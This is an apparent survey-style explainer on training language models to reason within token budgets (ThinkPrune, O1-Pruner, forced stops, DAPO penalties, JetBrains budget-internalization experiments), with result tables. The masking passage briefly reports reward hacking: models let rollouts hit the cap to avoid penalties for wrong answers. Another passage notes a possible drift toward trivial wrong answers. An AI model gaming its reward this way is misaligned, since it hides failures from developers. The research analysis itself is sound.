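- a correct answer earns exp(−α × z), where z is the number of standard deviations by which its length exceeds the average
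- a wrong answer earns −1
- an incomplete response loses a further 1

If α is 0.1, a correct answer one standard deviation shorter than average earns 1.11, and one that is one standard deviation longer earns 0.90. During training, responses shrank from the 512-token cap to about 350 tokens.

The software applied budget forcing only at test time. It gave the model 256 thinking tokens per step, inserted "Wait" between steps, and allowed 512 more tokens for the final answer. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

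| Thinking tokens | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 32% | 32% | 43% |
| 1,024 | 50% | 54% | 65% |
| 4,096 | 52% | 62% | 67% |
| No forcing, up to 32,000 in total | 58% | 67% | 65% |

The gains more likely came from learning to solve the problems in fewer tokens than from familiarity with the benchmark, which supplied both the GRPO and test problems. Without forcing, the model averaged 669 tokens after GRPO, against 5,158 for the fine-tuned model. Familiarity should also have raised the score without forcing, but that score fell by 2 points after GRPO.

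The shorter reasoning did not fully prepare the model for interruptions. Between 27% and 37% of its steps were still incomplete, either because the software inserted "Wait" before the model had given an answer or because the model kept reasoning after it was asked for a final answer. Xu and colleagues trained on rollouts with forced stops, which targets this problem directly. However, the experiment here covers one small model on easy problems, and no version included such training.

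### A forced stop or a budget in the prompt

A forced stop guarantees that the reasoning section stays within its budget, whereas a prompted budget works only if the model follows it, which even L1-Exact did imperfectly. But the whole response is guaranteed to stay within a budget only if the answer has a limit too.

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) cut off several models' reasoning partway through. On hard problems, stopping early sometimes made answers ten times as long as usual, because the models continued reasoning in the answer. When the researchers also made the models start with the final answer, responses to mathematics problems became shorter but less accurate. In programming tasks, the models moved their reasoning into code comments.

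NVIDIA reduces this problem with supervised fine-tuning. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes training examples that cut the reasoning off after 1,000 to 2,000 tokens but keep the original final answer. Before this training, the model compensated for small thinking budgets by writing longer answers, and often produced a second closing marker. The training eliminated both behaviors. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) applies similar cuts to 3% of its reasoning traces.

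This approach risks teaching the model to state conclusions it hasn't reached, because the original answer may depend on reasoning that was cut. Elastic Reasoning reinforces only correct answers that the model produced from the shortened trace, though some could be lucky guesses.

In principle, a prompted budget should produce better answers than a forced stop, because the model can plan a short solution from the start. But the near tie between L1-Max and E1-Math suggests that training can close much of the gap. Asking a model to hurry without training it to do so can also lower its accuracy. Wu and colleagues inserted a request to answer faster partway through the reasoning, which is a harsher test than stating a budget at the beginning. Some models gave up almost at once on hard problems, and accuracy fell by up to 30%.

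Forced stops suit users who don't know in advance how long they can wait. Qi and colleagues point out that if the first answer isn't good enough, the software can resume the same trace with a larger budget. A model that planned its solution around a prompted budget may have to start again. The two methods can also be used together, as in BudgetThinker's tests, where the prompt stated the budget and the software enforced it.

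## ThinkPrune: shortening reasoning by tightening a hard limit

L1, BudgetThinker and forced stops let the user set the budget, whereas in pruning the developer sets it during training and every user gets a model that reasons more briefly. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with almost no change to ordinary reinforcement learning. It cuts off every rollout at a hard limit, gives no reward if the rollout hasn't reached the right answer by then, and lowers the limit in rounds.

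### The reward and the schedule

reward = 1 if the first L tokens contain a correct final answer, otherwise 0

L is the limit on the combined length of the reasoning and the answer. Any low rollout cap works this way, but Hou and colleagues also state the limit in the system prompt, for example "The output of the assistant should be within 4000 tokens." Every prompt in a round has the same limit, as in BudgetThinker's early stages, so the model doesn't learn to follow other numbers.

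The team used GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem, on 2,470 problems from past AIME and AMC competitions. The full schedule has three rounds.

1. Train the model with a limit of 4,000 tokens.
2. Test the saved versions on AIME 2022 and 2023, and discard any whose accuracy is more than 10% below the original model's. The 10% is relative, so an original score of 40% allows a fall to 36%.
3. Take the remaining version with the shortest responses and train it with a limit of 3,000.
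4. Select again in the same way, train with a limit of 2,000, and select the final model.

Tightening the limit gradually keeps some rewards above 0 early in training. One of the models initially averaged 15,484 tokens on AIME 2024. If its first limit were 2,000 tokens, nearly all of its rollouts on similar problems would score 0, and GRPO would have few differences in reward to learn from. With a looser first limit, some correct rollouts fit and earn reward, and the model already writes less by the next round.

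### Accuracy and length

Hou and colleagues applied ThinkPrune to three models and tested them with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The averages in the table cover MATH-500, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench.

| Model | Limits in training | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | None | 56.8% | 10,355 | 29.4% | 15,484 |
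| | 4,000 | 58.2% | 5,232 | 29.0% | 8,301 |
| | 2,000 | 56.9% | 4,650 | 27.0% | 7,574 |
| | 4,000, 3,000, 2,000 | 57.4% | 3,574 | 27.1% | 5,631 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | None | 65.7% | 5,914 | 40.3% | 9,463 |
| | 4,000 | 64.0% | 4,037 | 37.2% | 6,366 |
| | 2,000 | 61.7% | 3,429 | 33.3% | 5,528 |
| | 4,000, 3,000, 2,000 | 63.2% | 3,370 | 36.5% | 5,301 |
| QwQ-32B | None | 85.6% | 8,763 | 78.8% | 13,822 |
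| | 4,000 | 83.5% | 5,300 | 76.3% | 8,787 |
| | 2,000 | 82.7% | 4,824 | 73.3% | 8,232 |
| | 4,000, 3,000, 2,000 | 82.4% | 4,494 | 72.5% | 7,631 |

In the paper's headline result, the first model's responses on AIME 2024 became half as long and its score fell by 2 points. The gradual schedule did better, shortening responses by 64% with a 2.3-point drop.

The first model's average accuracy over the four sets rose slightly. But it had previously learned only from R1's written traces, and DeepScaleR's higher scores show how much reinforcement learning on mathematics can improve the same model. The other two models had already had such training and lost 2.5 and 3.2 points over the full schedule, so their results are a better indication of how much accuracy is lost to pruning.

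Gradual tightening helped the two small models. DeepScaleR scored 1.5 points higher than with an immediate limit of 2,000 tokens, at about the same length, and the other model used 23% fewer tokens without losing accuracy. The comparison somewhat favours the gradual schedule because it includes three rounds of training instead of one. Gradual tightening did not improve QwQ-32B's accuracy. Hou and colleagues could shorten that model's AIME responses from about 14,000 tokens to 8,000 with little loss, but accuracy dropped sharply when they shortened responses beyond a certain point.

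The rule for selecting a version may matter as much as the limit. In Liu and colleagues' LASER experiments, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B trained with a hard limit of 2,048 tokens used 943 tokens and scored 45.5% on the same four sets. The ThinkPrune model trained with an immediate limit of 2,000 used 4,650 tokens and scored 56.9%. The training data and prompts also differed, but the most likely explanation for the gap is that Hou and colleagues stopped before accuracy had fallen far.

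None of the pruned models reliably keeps to its limit, so a strict limit still has to be enforced during generation. On AIME, the first model averaged nearly three times the 2,000-token limit of its last training round. Rollouts on the hardest problems probably seldom finished within the limit, so training did little to change them. Hou and colleagues take the long responses as a sign that the model can still reason at length on hard problems.

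Responses also became shorter on other subjects, although training used only math problems. The first model's responses shrank from 10,072 tokens to 4,639 on GPQA and from 2,816 to 1,243 on MMLU, and its accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points.

ThinkPrune also compares the hard limit with rewards that contain a length term, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. A single round with a 4,000-token limit tied with one such reward, EfficientReason, at 75.8% accuracy and just under 5,900 tokens. The full schedule matched the 75.1% accuracy of a length penalty from the Kimi k1.5 model with 14% fewer tokens. The hard limit is a cruder reward, but it has no weight to tune, though the developer still has to choose the limits and decide when to stop.

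### What the training removed

Hou and colleagues counted how often certain words and phrases appeared per thousand tokens in the first model's solutions to MATH-500. Expressions of hesitation, such as "Wait" and "Hold on", became much rarer after pruning. Phrases that introduce a check, such as "Double-check", became slightly rarer, while "Therefore" and "Let me compute" became slightly more common. The team also had GPT-4o label the steps of each solution, and the labels showed a similar shift from rechecking and alternative approaches toward calculation. *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), which uses a different pruning method, found the same change in vocabulary on AIME 2024.

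One of the paper's examples is the equation x = √(11 − 2x) + 4. The original model used 98 tokens to understand the problem, 455 to solve it and 1,216 for four rounds of checking. The pruned model used 100, 418 and 132 tokens for the same steps and checked only once. That check was worth keeping because squaring both sides also produces x = 1, which doesn't satisfy the original equation.

Hou and colleagues chose this example, but it fits the earlier finding that about half of ordinary reasoning comes after the model's last change of answer. The pruned model had not switched to shorthand either, since its text was about as predictable to another language model as before pruning. However, Hou and colleagues suggest that skipping some checks may slightly reduce accuracy.

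### O1-Pruner: rewarding solutions shorter than the model's own average

*O1-Pruner* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) rewards a solution for being shorter than the ones the model wrote before training, and adds a term that protects accuracy. It sets no length limit.

Luo and colleagues first sampled 512 solutions to each of 64 problems and sorted the solutions into four groups by length. Marco-o1-7B's accuracy fell steadily from 81.1% in the shortest group to 75.3% in the longest. They describe this as a consistent trend, but their other model, QwQ-32B-Preview, was least accurate in the shortest group, at 44.9%, and most accurate in the next, at 49.9%.

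Their objective compares the model in training with a reference model, which is a copy of it from before training:

maximize the average of (reference length ÷ tokens used − 1), while accuracy stays at or above the reference model's

Training can't easily enforce a condition like this, so Luo and colleagues turn it into a second term of the reward:

reward = (mean reference length ÷ tokens used − 1) + λ × (correct − reference accuracy)

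The length part is 0 for a solution of average length, 1 for a solution half that long and −0.5 for one twice that long. In the accuracy part, "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference accuracy is the fraction of the reference model's attempts at the same problem that succeeded. If the reference model always solves the problem, a correct answer adds nothing, and only a shorter solution can raise the reward. If it succeeds once in 16 attempts, a correct answer adds 0.94 × λ, so even a long solution scores well. The weight λ (lambda) was 2 in the main experiments.

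To save computing time, Luo and colleagues trained on solutions that the reference model had already written, 16 per problem for Marco and 12 for QwQ. They used the reward directly as the advantage. The table gives scores for the four rollouts from earlier sections, which have a mean length of 1,450 tokens and an accuracy of 0.75. The ThinkPrune columns show GRPO advantages in the first and last rounds.

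| Rollout | Tokens | Answer | ThinkPrune, limit 4,000 | ThinkPrune, limit 2,000 | O1-Pruner, length part | O1-Pruner, accuracy part | O1-Pruner, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | correct | +0.58 | +1 | +2.63 | +0.50 | +3.13 |
| B | 900 | correct | +0.58 | +1 | +0.61 | +0.50 | +1.11 |
| C | 3,000 | correct | +0.58 | −1 | −0.52 | +0.50 | −0.02 |
| D | 1,500 | wrong | −1.73 | −1 | −0.03 | −1.50 | −1.53 |

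With a limit of 4,000 tokens, all four rollouts fit, so ThinkPrune rewards only correctness. With a limit of 2,000, it discourages C's correct answer as strongly as D's wrong one, and still doesn't distinguish A from B. O1-Pruner barely reinforces or discourages C, and reinforces A nearly three times as strongly as B.

The objective protects accuracy less than it appears to, because its length term has no upper bound. A wrong answer of 300 tokens, scored against the same averages, would get 3.83 − 1.50 = 2.33, twice as much as B. With λ at 2, any wrong answer less than a third of the average length scores higher than a correct one of average length. Training only on the reference model's solutions limits this risk, since a model that rarely stops early produces few such answers. If training instead kept sampling from the model as it changed, the model could drift toward trivial wrong answers,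 as happened with the additive version of BARD.

Accuracy rose as solutions got shorter. Across three sets of mathematics problems, Marco went from 73.4% with 932 tokens to 76.8% with 554, and QwQ-32B-Preview went from 88.2% with 1,717 tokens to 89.3% with 1,121. Even with λ at 0, which removes the accuracy part of the reward, Marco improved to 74.8% with 527 tokens. Its shorter solutions were already more often correct, so rewarding brevity also rewarded correctness. Raising λ to 2 added 2 points with only 27 more tokens, while raising it to 5 lengthened solutions to 656 tokens with no further gain in accuracy.

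### How short is too short

Both methods shorten reasoning with little or no loss, so some of what these models wrote was unnecessary. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) examines where the losses start. It compares five training methods, using many versions of the same models trained with penalties of different strengths.

| Method | Treatment of length |
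|---|---|
| GRPO | No penalty; gives each response equal weight |
| DAPO | No penalty; gives each token equal weight |
| RLOO-LP | A correct answer earns 1 − α × s, where s rises from 0 to 1 as it gets longer relative to other correct answers |
| ALP | Subtracts β × tokens × the share of rollouts that are correct, counted as at least 1/16 |
| DRPO | Gives shorter correct answers more weight, but never discourages a correct one |

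ALP is Xiang and colleagues' method, which the section on L1-Max described. Nohara and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with all five methods, but trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base with only DAPO and ALP.

In most cases, accuracy rose with average length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. The first model showed this pattern on all four mathematics sets and two programming sets. The pattern was clearest for Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where the best version trained with ALP scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. Truncation doesn't explain the decline, because the first model's curves kept their shape when Nohara and colleagues doubled its response limit to 64,000 tokens.

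The peak does not always appear, though. On most of the sets, Qwen3-1.7B did at least as well without a penalty as with the best penalty. On AIME 2025, both Qwen3 models kept improving up to their longest average length, and Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 13.3% to 21.5%. Nohara and colleagues suggest that these problems are so hard that the peak lies beyond the lengths they tested. *When More Is Less* supports this explanation. It finds that the best length increases with a problem's difficulty and decreases with the model's ability.

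Nohara and colleagues also measured mode accuracy, which is how often a model's most common answer to a problem is correct. Mode accuracy kept rising with length even where ordinary accuracy had levelled off or begun to fall. An invented example with three problems and ten attempts at each shows how this can happen.

| Problem | Shorter reasoning: correct attempts | Most common answer | Longer reasoning: correct attempts | Most common answer |
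|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | right | 7 | right |
| 2 | 10 | right | 7 | right |
| 3 | 2 | wrong, given 8 times | 4 | right; the other 6 all differ |
| Total | 22 of 30 (73%) | 2 of 3 right | 18 of 30 (60%) | 3 of 3 right |

With longer reasoning, the model no longer consistently gives the same wrong answer to the third problem, but it also makes scattered errors on the two easy ones. The share of attempts that differ from the most common answer rises from 7% to 40%. In the real experiments, this share also rose at long lengths. In most settings, it was also high at very short lengths, where the model had not yet settled on an answer, and lowest near the length with the best accuracy.

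The best length therefore depends on how the developer expects people to use the model. In this example, the shorter reasoning is better for someone who asks once, while the longer reasoning is better for someone who runs ten attempts and takes a vote.

### A soft budget that was too small

A length penalty can also do damage that a general test doesn't reveal. Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, released in October, trained models that choose among given options and assign each a probability. Some of these models answer at once when they are at least 90% confident and otherwise reason first. The reward for a reasoning trace is:

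reward = improvement in the quality of the probabilities − 0.0001 × tokens beyond the budget

The budget is soft because a trace can exceed it and still earn a positive reward. A 2,100-token trace loses 0.16 in reward with a budget of 512 tokens and nothing with a budget of 3,072. As with ThinkPrune, the developer chooses the budget and the user never sees it.

Zhuang and colleagues tested several budgets on a model with 4 billion parameters. They used 2,986 held-out questions of the kinds it had trained on, and DecisionPivot, a set of computation-heavy decisions. DecisionPivot presents pairs of cases that differ in one decisive detail, and a model scores only if it gets both right.

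| Training | Held-out accuracy | Held-out tokens | DecisionPivot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 74.4% | 1,140 | 60.4% |
| Budget of 512 | 74.6% | 511 | 52.9% |
| Budget of 2,048 | 74.3% | 677 | 59.2% |
| Budget of 3,072 | 74.8% | 722 | 59.9% |
| No length penalty | 74.5% | 1,186 | 61.7% |

The 512-token budget roughly halved the model's reasoning length on both tests. It lowered the score by 7.5 points on DecisionPivot, where traces had averaged about 2,100 tokens, but caused no apparent loss on the held-out questions. A developer who checked only the held-out questions might therefore have chosen it. Removing the penalty gave the highest score on DecisionPivot, but about a third of the traces were still unfinished at 4,096 tokens, compared with a tenth under the 3,072-token budget.

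Even the looser budgets reduced accuracy on long computations. With a budget of 2,048 tokens, the model's accuracy rose 2.5 points on DecisionPivot cases that had previously taken it fewer than 512 tokens, but fell 5.9 points on cases that had taken 2,048 to 4,095. Most of that loss did not show in the overall score.

The same budgets helped a 9-billion-parameter model, which had a different problem. Before reinforcement learning, 54% of its DecisionPivot traces reached the 4,096-token limit without finishing. A budget of 2,048 tokens raised its score from 53.3% to 61.1%, although the model too lost accuracy on the long traces it had previously finished.

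## The JetBrains experiments: how a training cap limits later gains from longer reasoning

ThinkPrune tightens its length limit to shorten reasoning, but most developers who cap rollouts only want to save computing time. Zavidnyi and colleagues at JetBrains Research tested how a cap set for that purpose affects the model. At token limits near the training cap, their trained models did far better than the originals, but they gained little from larger limits and eventually fell well behind. The team calls this loss of benefit from extra tokens "budget internalization".

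### The reversal on AIME

The team trained three small reasoning models with GRPO on the DeepScaleR mathematics problems, which L1 also used. They capped rollouts at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens for Qwen3.5-4B, and at 1,000 or 2,000 for Gemma4-E2B and Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, which write shorter traces. The prompt did not mention the cap, and a rollout that hit it without an answer received a reward of 0.

The team trained each of the six combinations of model and cap for 300 steps with three random seeds. They tested the models on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025, with three responses to each problem. They let the models write up to 64,000 tokens, then calculated what each response would have scored under smaller limits. The table gives the averages for Qwen3.5-4B, where "base" means the model before this training.

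| Model | 4,000 tokens allowed | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | Tokens used at 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.1% | 7.8% | 38.9% | 65.6% | 78.3% | 27,320 |
| Trained with a 4,000 cap | 35.9% | 44.3% | 47.6% | 48.1% | 48.1% | 4,970 |
| Trained with an 8,000 cap | 24.3% | 50.2% | 53.7% | 53.7% | 53.7% | 6,220 |

The model trained with a 4,000-token cap beat the base model by 34.8 points when both were allowed 4,000 tokens, but trailed it by 30.2 points when both were allowed 64,000. At the higher limit, it used less than a fifth as many tokens as the base model, and nearly all its responses ended before reaching the limit.

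The other two models showed the same reversal, and so did every one of the 18 runs.

| Model | Training cap | Difference from base at the cap | Difference at 16,000 | Tokens used at 16,000, base | Tokens used, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E2B | 1,000 | +10.9 | −24.8 | 6,850 | 1,050 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 2,000 | +14.8 | −20.6 | 6,850 | 1,900 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 1,000 | +23.3 | −25.4 | 6,110 | 1,010 |
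| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 2,000 | +12.6 | −13.1 | 6,110 | 1,970 |

On average, each trained model outperformed its base model at twice the training cap but did worse at eight times the cap. A developer who tests only near the cap will therefore see a clear improvement and miss the loss at longer reasoning lengths.

The trained models did learn to reason with fewer tokens. Qwen3.5-4B scored 48.1% with about 5,000 tokens after training at the 4,000 cap, while the base model needed more than 14,000 to reach 38.9%. But a user with a hard question and plenty of time can no longer get the 78.3%.

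The effect also appeared when the team trained the models on 104 kinds of automatically generated reasoning puzzles instead of mathematics. At the largest limit, the trained models scored below their base models on AIME, by 25.0 points for Qwen, 15.0 for Gemma and 10.6 for Nemotron.

### Why scoring unfinished rollouts as zero shortens reasoning

Before training, Qwen3.5-4B solved 77% of the DeepScaleR problems with 64,000 tokens, but only 21% of its responses finished within 8,000. At least 56% of its responses were therefore correct solutions that would receive no reward under an 8,000-token cap.

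Suppose four rollouts attempt one problem under that 8,000-token cap. One gives the right answer after 5,000 tokens, and one gives a wrong answer. The software cuts off the other two, which would have reached the right answer after 12,000 and 19,000 tokens. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the first rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58. Training discourages the two cut-off solutions as strongly as the wrong one. It also can't reinforce any solution longer than 8,000 tokens, because none earns a reward.

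In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) express the incentive as a product:

average reward = share of rollouts that finish × accuracy of those that finish

If 60% of rollouts finish and 70% of those are correct, the average reward is 0.42. If training raises the share that finish to 90% while accuracy among them falls to 60%, the average reward rises to 0.54. Something similar happened when JetBrains researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an 8,000-token cap, which at first cut off about 40% of rollouts. Over the first 100 steps, total accuracy rose because more rollouts finished, while accuracy among the finished ones fell sharply. Part of that fall may have occurred only because attempts at harder problems had begun to finish.

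### Changing one part of the training at a time

To find the cause, Zavidnyi and colleagues retrained Qwen3.5-4B with the 8,000-token cap and changed one part of the method in each run. They also fine-tuned the model on two sets of its own solutions, without reinforcement learning. These runs used one seed each and 16 responses per AIME problem, so the baseline differs slightly from the averages above.

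| Training | Accuracy at 8,000 | Difference from base | Accuracy at 64,000 | Difference from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 9.2% | – | 78.8% | – |
| Standard GRPO | 50.4% | +41.3 | 56.5% | −22.3 |
| Easier data (GSM8K) | 20.7% | +11.6 | 72.0% | −6.8 |
| Harder data (Nemotron-RL-Math-v2) | 43.3% | +34.2 | 54.6% | −24.2 |
| Unfinished rollouts masked | 38.3% | +29.2 | 59.7% | −19.1 |
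| DAPO overlength penalty | 44.2% | +35.0 | 50.0% | −28.8 |
| Forced answers | 7.0% | −2.2 | 77.2% | −1.6 |
| No per-response length normalization | 48.4% | +39.3 | 55.6% | −23.1 |
| Weak KL penalty | 47.1% | +37.9 | 56.2% | −22.5 |
| Strong KL penalty | 32.4% | +23.2 | 70.1% | −8.6 |
| Fine-tuning on naturally short solutions | 7.8% | −1.4 | 83.0% | +4.3 |
| Fine-tuning on artificially cut solutions | 18.5% | +9.3 | 40.4% | −38.4 |

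Most of these scores have a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±10 points, so differences of a few points between runs mean little.

An 8,000-token cap would cut off 24% of the base model's responses to GSM8K and 79% of those to DeepScaleR. Training on GSM8K reduced the loss at 64,000 tokens from 22.3 points to 6.8, but it also reduced the gain at 8,000 tokens by about the same proportion. GSM8K problems are easier as well as shorter, so the smaller gain isn't surprising.

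The cap would cut off 99% of responses to Nemotron-RL-Math-v2, yet the loss was hardly larger than with DeepScaleR. One likely reason is that many groups contained no finished rollout, so the model learned nothing from them. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this problem reward starvation in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II*.

### Other ways to score an unfinished rollout

Three of the runs changed what happens to a rollout that reaches the cap. The table shows the GRPO advantages each rule would give four invented rollouts, with a cap of 8,000 tokens. The DAPO penalty starts 500 tokens before the cap. The last column assumes the forced answer is right.

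| Rollout | Zero reward | Masked | DAPO penalty | Forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tokens, correct | +1 | +1 | +1.18 | +0.58 |
| 7,750 tokens, correct | +1 | +1 | +0.51 | +0.58 |
| 6,000 tokens, wrong | −1 | −1 | −0.17 | −1.73 |
| Cut off at 8,000 | −1 | 0 | −1.52 | +0.58 |

**Masking** leaves unfinished rollouts out of the update, so training neither encourages nor discourages them. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a widely used variant of GRPO, argues that penalizing a solution for length alone can confuse a model about whether its reasoning was sound. In that paper, masking raised the score on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%. In the JetBrains experiment, most of the performance loss at 64,000 tokens remained despite masking, because the successful solutions that training reinforced still all fit within 8,000 tokens.

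Masking can also create a loophole, because a rollout that runs past the cap isn't penalized for a wrong answer. He et al. excluded unfinished rollouts from both the update and the group average. Finished answers became more accurate, but more and more rollouts hit the cap and total accuracy fell, which He et al. regard as a form of reward hacking. Masking brought no benefit on AIME 2024, even with 32,000 tokens allowed. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) found that masking a larger share of unfinished rollouts in reinforcement learning for programming produced faster early gains but a lower peak.

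**The DAPO overlength penalty** starts shortly before the cap and grows with each token:

- 0 up to the start of the penalty zone
- −(tokens into the zone ÷ length of the zone) within it
- −1 beyond the cap

In the original system, the zone ran from 16,384 to 20,480 tokens, so a response of 18,432 tokens lost 0.5. The training program adds this penalty to the correctness reward. *DAPO* reports a rise from 38% to 41% on AIME 2024 when the team introduced the penalty. It gives only one score for each version of the system, which doesn't show how accuracy changes with the number of tokens allowed.

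The JetBrains team used a zone of 512 tokens and got the largest loss at 64,000 tokens of any reinforcement learning run. In the invented example, the unfinished rollout scores the same as the wrong one with a zero reward, but much worse with the DAPO penalty. The penalty therefore increases the pressure to finish, which may explain the loss.

The penalty may also have been stronger than its inventors intended. *DAPO* scores a correct answer +1 and a wrong one −1, a gap of 2. Lamb and colleagues, who adapted the penalty for agents, point out that a developer who uses rewards of 0 and 1 must halve the penalty to keep the same balance between length and correctness. Zavidnyi and colleagues describe rewards of 0 and 1 with a penalty that reaches −1. Unless they rescaled it, length counted twice as much relative to correctness as it did in *DAPO*.

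*VL Norm* (2025) compared masking and the penalty on a number puzzle with a 3-billion-parameter model. Masking produced the longest responses and the penalty the shortest, and neither improved accuracy.

**Forced answers** almost eliminated the accuracy loss at 64,000 tokens. When a rollout reached the cap, the software ended its reasoning and gave the model up to 120 more tokens to answer. Rollouts with unfinished reasoning could still earn the full reward, so training put little pressure on the model to shorten its reasoning. However, accuracy at 8,000 tokens was slightly below the base model's.

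That last result probably understates what the model learned. The team tested it without forcing an answer at the limit, so any response still in progress at 8,000 tokens scored zero. Elastic Reasoning, which forced answers in both training and testing, did improve accuracy at small budgets. Forced-answer training may suit developers who will also force answers when people use the model.

### Length normalization and the KL penalty

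GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its length, which gives extra weight to short correct answers, so this bias was a plausible cause. The team divided by a fixed number instead, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* recommends. The result was almost the same as with standard GRPO, which rules this bias out as the main cause.

*DLER* (2025) attributes the accuracy lost under tight caps to a different part of the calculation, the advantage estimates. It reports that cutting off rollouts makes these estimates more variable and biased, and that normalizing over the whole batch instead of within each group restored accuracy. Zavidnyi and colleagues did not test batch-wide normalization.

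They did test a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. The name refers to Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here, it compares the probabilities that the trained model and a frozen copy of the original give to each token. GRPO's usual estimate for a token is:

r − ln(r) − 1, where r = probability in the original model ÷ probability in the trained model

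If the two models assign a token the same probability, r is 1 and the estimate is 0. If training has lowered the token's probability from 0.50 to 0.25, r is 2 and the estimate is 0.31. The training program averages these estimates, multiplies the average by a weight, β, and subtracts the result from the objective.

Setting β to 0.001 made no clear difference. Setting it to 0.01 reduced the loss at 64,000 tokens by 61% compared with standard GRPO, but also reduced the gain at 8,000 tokens by 44%.

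The team describes this as a trade-off, but its results at intermediate limits make the strong penalty look rather better than that.

| Training | 8,000 tokens allowed | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 9.2% | 34.2% | 65.4% | 78.8% |
| Standard GRPO | 50.4% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| GSM8K data | 20.7% | 52.7% | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| Strong KL penalty | 32.4% | 57.5% | 69.4% | 70.1% |

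The model with the strong penalty and the one trained on GSM8K both scored higher than the base model at every limit up to 32,000 tokens. Someone who can allow 32,000 tokens but not 64,000 would do better with either than with the base model or standard GRPO, although their 4-to-5-point leads over the base model at 32,000 are within the margin of error.

Many developers leave out the KL penalty. *DAPO* dropped it because a model has to change a lot to learn long reasoning. He and colleagues found that the penalty held back accuracy late in training. Neither reason applies well to a model that already reasons at length and needs to keep doing so.

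### Cut solutions and naturally short ones

The fine-tuning runs tested whether reinforcement learning itself was responsible. Zavidnyi and colleagues sampled solutions from Qwen3.5-4B and built two training sets, both with at most about 4,000 tokens of reasoning per solution.

- The first set contained correct solutions that had ended on their own within the limit.
- For the second, the team took longer solutions, cut the reasoning at 4,096 tokens, forced an answer and kept those that were correct.

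Both runs had the same number of training steps. The model trained on naturally short solutions still benefited from extra tokens as before, scoring 83.0% at 64,000 tokens. The model trained on cut solutions scored 40.4% at the same length, a larger drop than any of the reinforcement learning runs caused. A model can therefore internalize a budget from ordinary supervised examples, but short examples alone don't cause this.

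The team says the two sets differ only in how the reasoning ends, but they probably also differ in difficulty, since the model is more likely to finish easier problems within 4,000 tokens. The cut examples are still flawed because they teach the model to stop before it has finished reasoning, without teaching it to plan a shorter solution. This may explain why fine-tuning on them gained only 9.3 points at 8,000 tokens, compared with 41.3 for GRPO, which reinforces solutions that fit within the token limit.

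### Making the trained model continue

If the trained model were just stopping too soon, making it continue should restore the lost accuracy. The team tested this with budget forcing on the Qwen3.5-4B model trained with the 4,000-token cap, inserting "Wait" up to four times. With 64,000 tokens allowed, accuracy did not change on AIME but rose by 2.7 points on GPQA-Diamond and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench.

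The team concludes that training compressed the model's reasoning and didn't just teach it to stop early. But prompting the model to continue added only about 2,600 tokens on AIME, leaving responses far shorter than the base model's 27,000. The experiment shows that the model doesn't return to long reasoning when prompted to continue, but it doesn't test whether another 20,000 tokens would help.

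The opposite test gives better evidence of compression. When forced to answer after about 4,000 tokens, the base model scored 9.4% on AIME and 60.3% on GPQA-Diamond, while the trained model scored 35.9% and 67.2% without forcing. So the trained model had learned to solve more problems in few tokens, especially on AIME.

### Smaller losses on science and programming

Budget internalization can be useful on tasks that need less reasoning. The table compares Qwen3.5-4B before and after training on mathematics with the 8,000-token cap. Both versions could use up to 64,000 tokens in the test.

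| Test | Base accuracy | Base tokens | Trained accuracy | Trained tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 78.3% | 11,150 | 76.1% | 4,560 |
| LiveCodeBench | 44.4% | 38,320 | 43.4% | 8,310 |

The trained model used 59% fewer tokens than the base model on the science questions and 78% fewer on the programming problems, and scored 1 or 2 points lower. The base model had not finished 45% of its LiveCodeBench responses at 64,000 tokens, so many of its extra tokens were in attempts that scored nothing.

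The tighter cap of 4,000 tokens lowered scores by about 9 points on both tests. Nemotron trained with a 2,000-token cap scored 4.2 points lower than its base model on LiveCodeBench but 4.0 points higher on GPQA-Diamond. Whether a cap lowers accuracy therefore depends on how much reasoning the task needs, and a developer can find out only by measuring accuracy and length at several limits.

### Caps that did less damage

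He and colleagues found no comparable loss on AIME 2024. After training with an 8,000-token cap, their 7-billion-parameter model was still as accurate when allowed 32,000 tokens, while its average response shrank from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400. When they then raised the cap, responses grew longer and accuracy rose. In a controlled comparison, a run that raised the cap from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens reached about 60% accuracy, the same as a run capped at 16,000 throughout, in about 100 fewer hours.

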